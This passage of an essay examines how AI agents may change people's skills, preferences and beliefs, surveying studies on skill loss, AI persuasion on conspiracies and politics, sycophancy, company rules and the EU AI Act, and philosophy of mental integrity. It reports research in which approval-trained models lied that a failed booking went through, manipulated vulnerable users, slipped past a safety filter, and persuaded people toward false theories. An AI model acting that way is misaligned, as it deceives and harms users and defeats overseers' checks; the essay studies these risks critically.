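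*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), however, found no sign that using AI harmed people's performance once it was gone, and those with less education did slightly better for having used it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) notes that call-centre workers who lost their AI assistant during outages still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it. Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but their work was more often either good or poor, possibly because some had learned from AI while others had relied on it instead of learning.

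Most of these experiments tested people minutes after the help ended, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Yao's own data cover a longer period. Among 10,419 competitive programmers, those whose practice patterns suggested AI use improved slightly more slowly after ChatGPT's release, though the difference was not clear among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao inferred AI use from how people submitted their solutions, and better learners may use AI better. Together, the studies provide fairly strong evidence that people learn less when a tool does their practice for them, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose what they already know.

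### Wants

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. Elster was criticizing the idea that society should aim to satisfy people's wants. By that standard, if the fox no longer wants the grapes, he has lost nothing by being unable to reach them.

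The fox's surroundings changed him without anyone speaking to him. An AI could change Ruth in the same way by removing options. If her agent declined every late invitation on her behalf, she might come to find parties tedious, and its refusals would then appear to have matched her tastes all along.

But people who never adapted would be miserable. A dancer with a ruined knee is better off if she becomes interested in teaching, and few people would call that sour grapes. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that people often have good reason to adjust their wants to what is possible, and that such wants deserve respect if the person would endorse them on reflection. Elster allowed for something similar when he contrasted the fox, whose wants change without his awareness because frustration is unpleasant, with a person who deliberately cultivates wants she can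 satisfy.

Elster also used reversibility to distinguish adaptation from learning. If Ruth loses interest in parties because she has tried quiet evenings and found them better, she should still prefer quiet evenings when the invitations return. If she was only adjusting to the lack of invitations, she may want to go to parties again. The test requires someone to bring the option back, and an agent that treats her present contentment as success has no reason to do that. The test is also imperfect, because habit alone can keep a lost want from returning.

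Choosing may change what people want. In an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956, women rated household products such as a toaster and a desk lamp, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences and repeated the design for decades.

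In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose Ruth rates a toaster and a lamp at 6 each, though on most days she would give the toaster 5 and the lamp 7. She will probably choose the lamp, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 5 and 7. The choice only revealed a preference she already had, though the new gap looks like an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen found such a gap even in people who gave both ratings *before* choosing.

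Later experiments avoided the problem by making the choice uninformative. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that they were told had flashed up too briefly to read. No destinations had appeared, so the choice could not reveal any preference. After people learned which destination they had "chosen", they rated it more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the choice. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though by less than the older design suggested.

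If the last result holds outside the laboratory, an agent that consults Ruth more could also change her taste more, which is awkward for its designers. Offering her two pairs of curtains may shift her taste towards the pair she picks, while buying a pair for her may leave her taste unchanged.

### Side effects and the way back

A defender of the principle can accept that all these pathways exist and reply that the changes they cause in people are side effects. Ruth's agent plans her weeks to make them go well, and it gains nothing if she forgets how to plan. Path-specific training formalizes this difference between intended effects and side effects. The defender can add that surroundings are easy to restore, since Ruth can dismiss the agent, take back her calendar and become a competent planner again.

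Both replies have some force, but lost skills are a hard case for both. A doctor who prescribes a drug doesn't intend its side effects, but still has to warn the patient and watch for them. Someone who builds a planning agent can likewise foresee that its users will plan less, and so has a duty to check what happens to them, even if the change is unintended. The loss of skill may also be more than a side effect. If Ruth renews her subscription because she can no longer manage without the agent, the company profits from her lost skill, and if the agent's training score counted renewals, her lost skill would raise that score.

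When the surroundings are restored, the person changes back more slowly. In the middle row of the table about Ruth's sleep, three quarters of the change remains a month after the lights return to normal. Skills are harder still to recover, because regaining them takes practice, and for a while Ruth will do the task worse than the agent would. The more skill she has lost, the harder it is for her to stop using the agent, even though the button that dismisses it works as well as ever.

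The Norwegian doctors show that people who already have a skill can sometimes return to it. It is less clear what their case means for a student who has used AI from the start, because he has no earlier competence to return to. The fair comparison for him is with what he would have learned without the AI, and this is the comparison the effects reading requires. An agent that did his exercises only to get them done would pass under the aims reading. It would also pass under the means reading, provided that handing over a finished exercise counts as acting on things outside him.

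Staying able to work without an AI takes deliberate effort. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it. Ruth's agent could likewise leave every fourth week for her to plan. But it would then be withholding help to preserve her ability to plan, which a rule to act only on her surroundings doesn't require.

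### Surroundings that people arrange for themselves

People also use these pathways on themselves. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Students do something similar when they leave their phones in another room. Duckworth, White and colleagues (2016), in *A Stitch in Time*, randomly assigned some students to remove temptations from their surroundings and others to resist them by willpower. Those who changed their surroundings reported more success meeting their study goals over the week.

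The people in these examples may want only to get through the evening, but others arrange their surroundings to change themselves. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a test of a savings account for smokers in the Philippines. Customers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave the money to charity. Smokers randomly chosen to be offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass than those not offered it. The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake.

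The account changed only the smokers' finances, and had the lasting effect on them that they wanted. A strict aims reading still rules it out, as it ruled out training a habit for Ruth, even though the smokers chose the goal, the penalty and when to start. An agent could offer the same kind of arrangement more cheaply, by locking a phone or holding a deposit. It might still reach few of the people who would benefit, because only 11% of the smokers who heard about the account opened one.

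## Assistants that talk: help that works by changing beliefs

Ruth asks her agent whether she can make up for short nights by sleeping late on Sundays. She doesn't know, so an answer can help her only by changing her beliefs, whereas a lamp can do its job without changing anyone's mind. Taken strictly, the principle forbids the agent from answering her, just as it forbids option (d), reporting the evidence on sleep.

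Hardly anyone wants that, or an assistant that may change their mind by any means. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the fluent conversation and close personalisation that make assistants especially helpful also leave people open to inappropriate influence. Anyone who applies the principle to conversation therefore has to separate acceptable changes of belief from unacceptable ones.

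### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An agent that informs Ruth tells her what is relevant to her question, whichever answer it supports, and lets her draw her own conclusion. If it is trying to persuade her, it starts from a conclusion and looks for ways to bring her to it. Persuasion can be honest. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking chooses which facts to stress, but doesn't need to invent any. But if a good study found that Sunday lie-ins do help, an agent informing Ruth would mention it, while one persuading her to go to bed earlier might not.

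Manipulation is harder to define. In a leading account, *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that there are standards for beliefs, wants and feelings. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of the standards that the manipulator himself accepts. On this account, Ruth's agent manipulates her if it works up her guilt about a habit it regards as harmless, but not if it warns her about a gas leak, however frightened she becomes. The account explains why lies and guilt trips are both manipulative, and why an emotional appeal can be proper.

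But suppose a sleep coach believes that everyone should be terrified of screens, and tells Ruth lurid stories until she is. On Noggle's account he is not manipulating her, because he is trying to give her the fear he believes she ought to have. A defender can reply that the coach is merely misguided, but it seems odd that a cynic who told her the same stories with the same effect would be manipulating her when the coach was not. The account fits AI systems even less well, because it depends on what the influencer believes, and a model may just repeat whatever has worked. For such a model, it is more useful to ask whether it would have told Ruth the same thing if the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion.

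### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of it, while the others discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

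According to the original figures, in the first experiment belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. Two months later, the effect had not measurably faded. Even people who rated their theory extremely important to them shifted by about six points.

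In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and they still show belief falling by about 20% and staying down for two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

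Follow-up studies suggest that the evidence persuaded people. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people and reports that the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also persisted when people thought the AI was human. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. These conversations are still wrong under a strict aims reading.

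The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on the same 100-point scale, and the share of the model's checkable claims that were clearly false when it argued for the theory.

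| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But participants could not tell which kind of conversation they were in. They rated the AI that misled them as more informative, more collaborative and making stronger arguments than the one that corrected them, and as about equally unbiased.

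The last row of the table matters most for the difference between informing and manipulating. When instructed to be accurate, the model made few clearly false claims but still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false. It could do this by choosing which true things to mention. Checking an assistant's statements one at a time would catch most, but not all, of the harm in this experiment.

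### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with tens of thousands of British adults. Each participant rated a political statement, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position and varied how the models argued.

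Information about the person made AI only slightly more persuasive in these experiments, although many people fear that AI will persuade by learning a person's weak points. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the published version that telling the model about the person's views, or training it on personal data such as age and party, added an average of only 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

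Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the person's view, and had the chatbot use the best of at least twelve. With this method, a small open model that anyone could run cheaply became about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

At first sight this is reassuring, since giving people facts is what informing consists of. But the facts got worse as the persuasion got better:

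- When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.
- The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

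Falsehood does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make evidence up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of trying to produce many claims quickly. The most persuasive combination averaged 22 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone can check in nine minutes. A person given that many reasons may be persuaded by how many there are. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would explain why false claims worked about as well as true ones.

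A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. Tailoring did make a large difference in the *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment, perhaps because people's circumstances matter more for personal advice than age and party do for politics. Every conversation is also partly tailored, because the model responds to what the person writes.

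People may not sit through nine minutes of dense political argument outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the main limit on how much chatbots can change public opinion. It is less of a limit for an agent that talks to Ruth every day about her own affairs, because she starts those conversations herself.

### Suggestions that write themselves into a person's views

A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Judges who read the posts found that the assistant had influenced the opinions in them. It also shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

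Each suggestion is a kind of default, a few grey words the writer can take or ignore, so on the means reading the assistant changes only what is on the screen. *Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how it also changes the writer. People who write with such an assistant shift from searching their own memory for ideas to judging and elaborating on the ideas it presents. A writer might reject half the suggestions and still end up discussing the assistant's topics instead of her own. Participants in the 2023 experiment took the survey right after writing, so the results do not show how long their new opinions lasted.

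### Flattery and dependence

Sycophancy makes people surer of opinions they already hold. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel they had had, those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

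In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026), the psychologist Scott Compton and the AI researcher Arjun Nagendran explain why this could affect more than one quarrel. People learn social skills because others respond differently to different behaviour, as when a joke falls flat or an apology works. They argue that an assistant that approves of everything removes this signal. If Ruth tells it only that it did a bad job, it apologises, and she doesn't learn that a colleague wouldn't have known what to fix. They worry most about adolescents, who are still learning these skills, but they offer an argument and a research agenda, not new data. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, do report that sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

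The evidence on emotional dependence is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness, more dependence on the chatbot and less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

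Compton and Nagendran propose a second model that would predict how a person's words would affect someone else, so that the assistant could use the predictions to give feedback. Such an assistant would shape Ruth's social skills on purpose, while the flattering one shapes them by neglect. Under the aims reading, only the useful assistant is at fault.

### Influence that nobody asked for

The researchers in the political experiments told their models to persuade. Training on user approval can produce influence without any such instruction. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 20 reward it for encouraging a bad habit, and that each type of reply earns a thumbs-up with these (invented) probabilities:

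| | 980 ordinary users | 20 vulnerable users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest advice | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Encouragement | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the assistant gives everyone honest advice, it can expect 784 + 6 = 790 thumbs-up. If it encourages everyone, it can expect 294 + 18 = 312. It does best by telling the two groups apart, then advising the first honestly and encouraging the second, for a total of 784 + 18 = 802. Training that strengthens whatever earns approval therefore favours learning who is vulnerable, even though nobody set that as a goal and the gain over honest advice for everyone is only 1.5%.

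Williams and Carroll found this pattern with simulated users. They started with small models that already had safety training, then repeatedly collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained the models on them. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to question whether they should travel at all, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

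The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began steering users away from booking, and the filter had trouble detecting this. This is a small example of what Russell worried about. The model could not make the booking, so it raised its score by making the user want the booking less.

Other precautions also did little. In a setting that resembled therapy, the model went on encouraging harmful behaviour even when up to three quarters of its training data consisted of standard safety examples. Those examples improved its scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. A short planning horizon didn't help either, because most of the manipulation took one or two exchanges.

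The models' written reasoning is a further problem for Noggle's account. When a model encouraged a vulnerable user's drug habit, it nearly always described this in its reasoning as good for the user. If we take that reasoning at face value, the model was not trying to make the user fall short of the model's own standards, so on Noggle's account it was not manipulating them. Williams and Carroll caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and suggest that training had taught the model to justify whatever earned approval.

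Something similar but milder has happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

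### Three sets of rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and the European Union restricts manipulative AI by law. Neither the documents nor the law forbids changing the person as such.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its main test is whose purpose the influence serves, and it counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. An agenda is hard to identify in a model that flatters only because flattery once earned approval, so the Spec covers sycophancy with a separate rule. It also tells the assistant to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage emotional reliance on itself, which is closer to a rule about how the influence affects the person. On politics, it allows persuasive writing for a general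 audience but not content meant to manipulate the views of particular people or groups. Based on evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-heavy writing for a general audience may be the more effective of the two.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, whether influence is acceptable depends on the method. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which rules out the misleading but mostly accurate arguments in the 2026 conspiracy experiment. The constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Reliance has a different test, which is whether the person would endorse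 relying on Claude if she thought about it. This test concerns the change in the person, and it has the weakness seen in Bob's case, because the assistant may have helped to produce the endorsement.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. This second ban applies even without a manipulative technique, but the system must distort the person's behaviour and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

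The Act's test therefore depends on both method and harm, and a change in someone's beliefs counts only if it affects what they do. A company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the text covers systems with that "objective" or that "effect". This wording could cover influence that emerges from training on approval, but the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about manipulative techniques that a model learned without anyone intending it.

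Applied to cases from this section and to Ruth's sixth option, the rules seem to give these verdicts:

| What the assistant does | Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes Ruth's mind with sound evidence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Talks her into wanting less sleep, to improve its score | Forbidden as steering | Forbidden if it misleads her or exploits a weakness | Banned only if the technique is manipulative or deceptive and significant harm is likely |
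| Says a failed booking went through | Forbidden | Forbidden | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| Flatters her every day for a year | Against the rules | Against the rules | Probably not covered |

The last row shows the Act's main gap. A year of flattery might leave Ruth more stubborn and dependent without causing any single decision that a court could trace to it. The company rules do cover flattery, but each company enforces its own rules, and its model may not follow them. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, when standard GPT-4o was told to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. The more recent GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

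## Whether acting on the mind directly is worse than acting through surroundings

Suppose Ruth's agent could make her sleepy by half past ten either by dimming the lamps or by releasing a harmless sedative into the bedroom air. Either way, she would feel just as drowsy and sleep just as well. The means reading allows the lamps and forbids the sedative, because it lets the agent act only on things outside her. Most people would probably agree, but it is hard to say what justifies treating the two differently. If nothing does, the means reading may reflect little more than a dislike of drugs.

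### A spray and a coat of paint

In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Thomas Douglas (2018) similarly compares two prisons where inmates keep attacking one another. One superintendent releases a corridor spray that acts on the brain and weakens extreme aggressive impulses. The other paints the corridors a soothing green, and seeing the green weakens the same impulses. Violence falls in both prisons.

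Douglas makes the two cases as similar as he can in other respects. Both superintendents announce what they are doing, and the spray is visible. Neither measure breaks the law, endangers anyone's health or has other significant effects on the mind. The calming effects last equally long and prevent equally serious harm. The inmates consented to neither measure. Douglas expects most readers to find the spray at least somewhat objectionable, and he sees nothing wrong with the walls. He cites no survey and addresses his argument only to people who share both reactions.

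To test whether the calming spray seems worse than the paint because it enters inmates' bodies, Douglas imagines another prison, where a respiratory virus is spreading. The superintendent releases a spray that makes infected inmates less infectious but does nothing for their own symptoms. This antiviral spray enters the body just as the calming spray does and prevents as much harm. Douglas thinks many people would object to it too, but less strongly. Since both sprays invade the body equally, something else must explain the difference in how strongly people object, most likely that only the calming spray changes what inmates feel and want.

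If so, rules that protect only the body miss part of what is wrong with the calming spray. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have argued on similar grounds that the law should protect minds in their own right. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) call this a right to *mental integrity*, a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already names mental integrity alongside physical integrity.

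Merkel suggested another explanation to Douglas, that each of us has a proper sphere of influence. A superintendent may choose the colour of her prison's walls, much as a shopkeeper may decorate her shop to put customers in a good mood, but the chemistry of an inmate's brain is outside her sphere. Douglas asks why. If the reason is that the brain is part of the inmate's body, the explanation is bodily invasion again. If the reason is that she is interfering with his mind, it needs more detail, because she may change his mind in many ways, such as by telling him truthfully that he will be released tomorrow or by trying to make him less aggressive through education. So the fault must lie in how the spray changes him. But that method would be wrong whoever used it, so the superintendent's sphere of influence adds nothing to the explanation.

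Even if the explanation worked, it would not support the means reading for an AI agent. Ruth's lamps and calendar belong to her, not to the agent or the company that runs it, so the agent may change them only with her permission.

The most prominent objection in this literature is that the spray is an *arational influence*, one that changes someone's mind without giving them reasons. Douglas quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that education treats people as equals, because a teacher must be able to justify what she teaches and the student may change the teacher's mind, while someone who alters a person biomedically is acting on an object. The objection has to be that the spray's first effect, weakening the violent urge, does not come about through the inmate's reasoning, as it would if he had become calmer by reading novels about victims of violence. It cannot be that the spray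 stops him from reasoning, since he may reason better without the urge.

But the green paint in Douglas's example works through an automatic process that the inmate is not aware of. It gives the inmate no reason to stay calm, so it is as arational as the spray. Ruth's lamps likewise make her sleepy without giving her a reason to go to bed.

Finally, the walls work through perception and the spray does not. Douglas considers two reasons why this might matter. One is that people can monitor an influence that they perceive. However, the inmates can see the spray as well as the paint, and in neither case can they observe the process that calms them. The other is that perception might make an influence easier to resist. An inmate could try to resist the walls at three points:

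- He could avoid seeing them, but only by an extreme measure such as keeping his eyes shut for hours. He could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask.
- He could look at them and try not to believe that they are green, but people have no such control over what they perceive.
- He could try to stop the green from calming him, but the process is automatic. At best he could work himself into a rage, which might counteract the spray too.

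Douglas then stipulates that resisting the walls and resisting the spray cost the same, and finds that the spray still seems worse.

Douglas concludes that people with both reactions face a trilemma. They could accept that the spray's mental effects are as innocent as those of the walls, and object to the spray mainly because it enters the body. But then the calming spray is hardly worse than the antiviral one, and its effect on the body explains most of the wrong even though it seems less important than its effect on the mind. They could instead object to the walls as seriously as to the spray, which would also cast doubt on many nudges that hardly anyone minds. Or they could maintain that the spray's mental effects are worse, without a satisfying explanation of why. He does not say which option is best. The last gives designers little help in new cases where people's reactions may differ.

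One reason to prefer the first option is that readers' reactions to the spray may be unreliable. In ordinary life, when someone drugs other people without their consent, the drug is often hidden, risky and hard to avoid. Readers are told that this spray is none of these things, but they may still respond as if it were, which would make their unease poor evidence about this spray, though good evidence about real ones.

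### What the senses add

Bublitz and Merkel defend a moral difference between direct and indirect interventions. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) describes an *indirect* intervention as one that reaches the mind through the senses, even if the person doesn't consciously notice it, and then passes through psychological processes. A *direct* intervention reaches the brain by another route, as a drug or an electric current does. Bublitz and Merkel argue that people have most control over what they consciously perceive, because they can think about it before it changes them. For example, if someone tells Ruth that she needs less sleep, she can ask how they know before she accepts the claim, but a sedative would affect her without giving her that chance.

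Every intervention changes the brain, so this distinction does not depend on that. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, agree with Bublitz that even talk therapy begins with a physical process in the brain. They also say they will consider his suggestion that active participation is one part of control. That suggestion would be hard to reconcile with the means reading. Ruth takes an active part in a conversation about sleep but not in having her lamps dimmed, so a rule based on participation would often favour talking to her over rearranging her room.

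How an influence enters the mind is also an imperfect guide to how much control a person has over it. Suppose an implant made Ruth hear the words "it's eleven o'clock" by stimulating her brain. The message would bypass her ears, but she could doubt it and look at a clock. An image that flashes past too quickly for her to notice enters through her eyes, but she has no chance to assess it. If control is what matters, designers should assess it directly. They would then be more suspicious of a ranked feed than they would be under the means reading, because Ruth can assess each post but not the selection.

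### Several weaker differences

In *The Similarity Thesis*, Viktor Ivanković (2023) offers a more modest defence of the common reaction. He compares pairs of influences that Ruth might meet in a day. One doctor wears a white coat to make patients more trusting, while another sprays the examination room with oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust. One city creates more parks to reduce suicides, while another adds a little lithium to the water. The Similarity Thesis holds that if the behavioural effects are equally strong and neither influence has side effects, any moral conclusion about the coat or the parks applies equally to the oxytocin or the lithium.

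Ivanković rejects the thesis, but he thinks no single difference is enough to defeat it. Bodily invasion matters, though less than people expect. A doctor might secretly use a vanilla scent to produce the same trust as oxytocin. Patients inhale both, yet inhaling the scent seems to add little to whatever is wrong with influencing them secretly.

Ivanković gives more weight to what people can do about an influence once they know of it. A student who knows that her cafeteria puts vegetables at eye level may be able to stop the layout from affecting her choice. If she knows that the cafeteria sprays the air with a drug that makes people want vegetables, then unless she avoids inhaling it, she can resist the desire only after she has it. Ivanković cites research in which a simple questionnaire removed the effect of how doctors had framed a medical choice.

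A university could use this difference to give students control. It could announce that it uses health-promoting techniques and put the details in optional booklets. Students who want the help could leave the booklets unread, and those who don't could read them, which would stop the layout from influencing them but would not stop the spray.

Knowing about an influence helps people resist it in some surroundings but not others. Ivanković concedes that coloured walls and city parks are harder to counteract, because people keep being exposed to them. The Afghan savings default worked even though people knew about it, and knowing why the lamps are dim probably won't keep Ruth awake. So when a designer claims that people can resist an influence once they know about it, someone should test the claim on that particular influence.

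Disclosure also matters for society as a whole. Anyone who visits the cafeteria can see where the vegetables are and complain, but detecting an invisible drug takes equipment. Ivanković thinks this makes environmental influence easier to control democratically. The advantage shrinks when software personalises the surroundings, because outsiders may then need the company's records to detect the influence.

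The last main difference concerns the defence that some choice architecture is unavoidable, so a nudge merely replaces one influence with another of the same kind. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), replies that this would also excuse the cafeteria's spray, because body chemistry influences every choice of food. Salty food, for example, affects the hormones that make people thirsty, and thirst affects what they buy. The spray merely replaces some of these chemical influences with others.

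A defender of nudges might answer that the spray is deliberate whereas ordinary body chemistry is accidental, but nudges also deliberately replace accidental arrangements. The defender might instead say that the spray's influence is stronger or feels different, but Douglas can imagine a spray for which neither is true. Douglas regards an appeal to the right to bodily integrity as the most promising answer, but a risky one, because that right probably rests on a deeper right to govern oneself, which critics say nudges also infringe.

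Ivanković answers that running a cafeteria requires the staff to arrange the food somehow, whereas they can easily avoid adding drugs to the air. He notes one exception, the choice of a ventilation system, which affects how much oxygen people get and therefore how well they concentrate. Nobody seems to object to that choice, which supports his view that necessity makes a difference.

Ivanković thinks these differences together are enough to make environmental influence less troubling. He admits that people's immediate dislike of the spray is unlikely to come from such a complicated set of reasons, so his account may justify the reaction without explaining it. He also admits that the reasons don't all apply in every case. A diner, for example, has to paint its walls some colour, but it doesn't have to choose a red that makes people hungry, and customers can't easily avoid seeing it.

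For an AI agent, this results in several separate tests. Ruth can anticipate the eleven o'clock lock and discuss it with a friend, but the agent didn't have to install it. A shopping agent has to put some product first, but Ruth may not know how it chose. Both agents act only on her surroundings, so they get the same verdict under the means reading, but Ivanković's reasons support them to different degrees and on different grounds.

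### A right against influence that ignores reasons

Andreas Schmidt and Neil Levy both defend nudges by arguing that they can treat people as rational. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022), extends both defences to drugs, which would mean that they don't separate acting on surroundings from acting on the mind directly. In his main example, inmates drink too little because their cafeteria is cool, so the staff spray the air with a natural hormone that causes thirst. For Schmidt, a way of deciding is rational if it reliably helps a person achieve their ends in that type of environment. Thirst normally helps people in this way, and the hormone makes it more effective. On that account the spray enhances the inmates' rationality, even though they can't avoid it and never agreed to it.

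Douglas has since argued for drawing the line elsewhere. The abstract of his 2026 book, *Protecting Minds*, describes a right against having one's mental states changed by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Drugs administered without consent are the clearest violations. Some psychological influences also violate the right, including subliminal images and loot boxes, the random rewards in computer games that condition players to keep going. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right covers only significant changes, so green walls might not violate it.

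A change to someone's mind may be more significant when the altered mental state is more important. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about one page of the book, gives the example of a belief in the scientific method, which matters because so many other beliefs depend on it. An attachment to a friend who died long ago may matter simply because the person thinks it does. Douglas is unsure how to count later effects, such as whether slipping someone a mood-lifting drug is worse if, partly as a result, they develop a passion for model trains. Designers of AI agents face this question whenever a small change in someone's surroundings slowly changes what that person cares about.

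*The Right to Mental Autonomy* reaches a similar position by defining the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons, which protects against all nonrational interventions, including drugs. The main objection to such rights is that they condemn too much. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists this as the first problem for the project behind Douglas's book, because the right might make standard marketing techniques unethical. A defender of the right could reply that some standard marketing *is* unethical, or that most of it changes people too little to violate the right.

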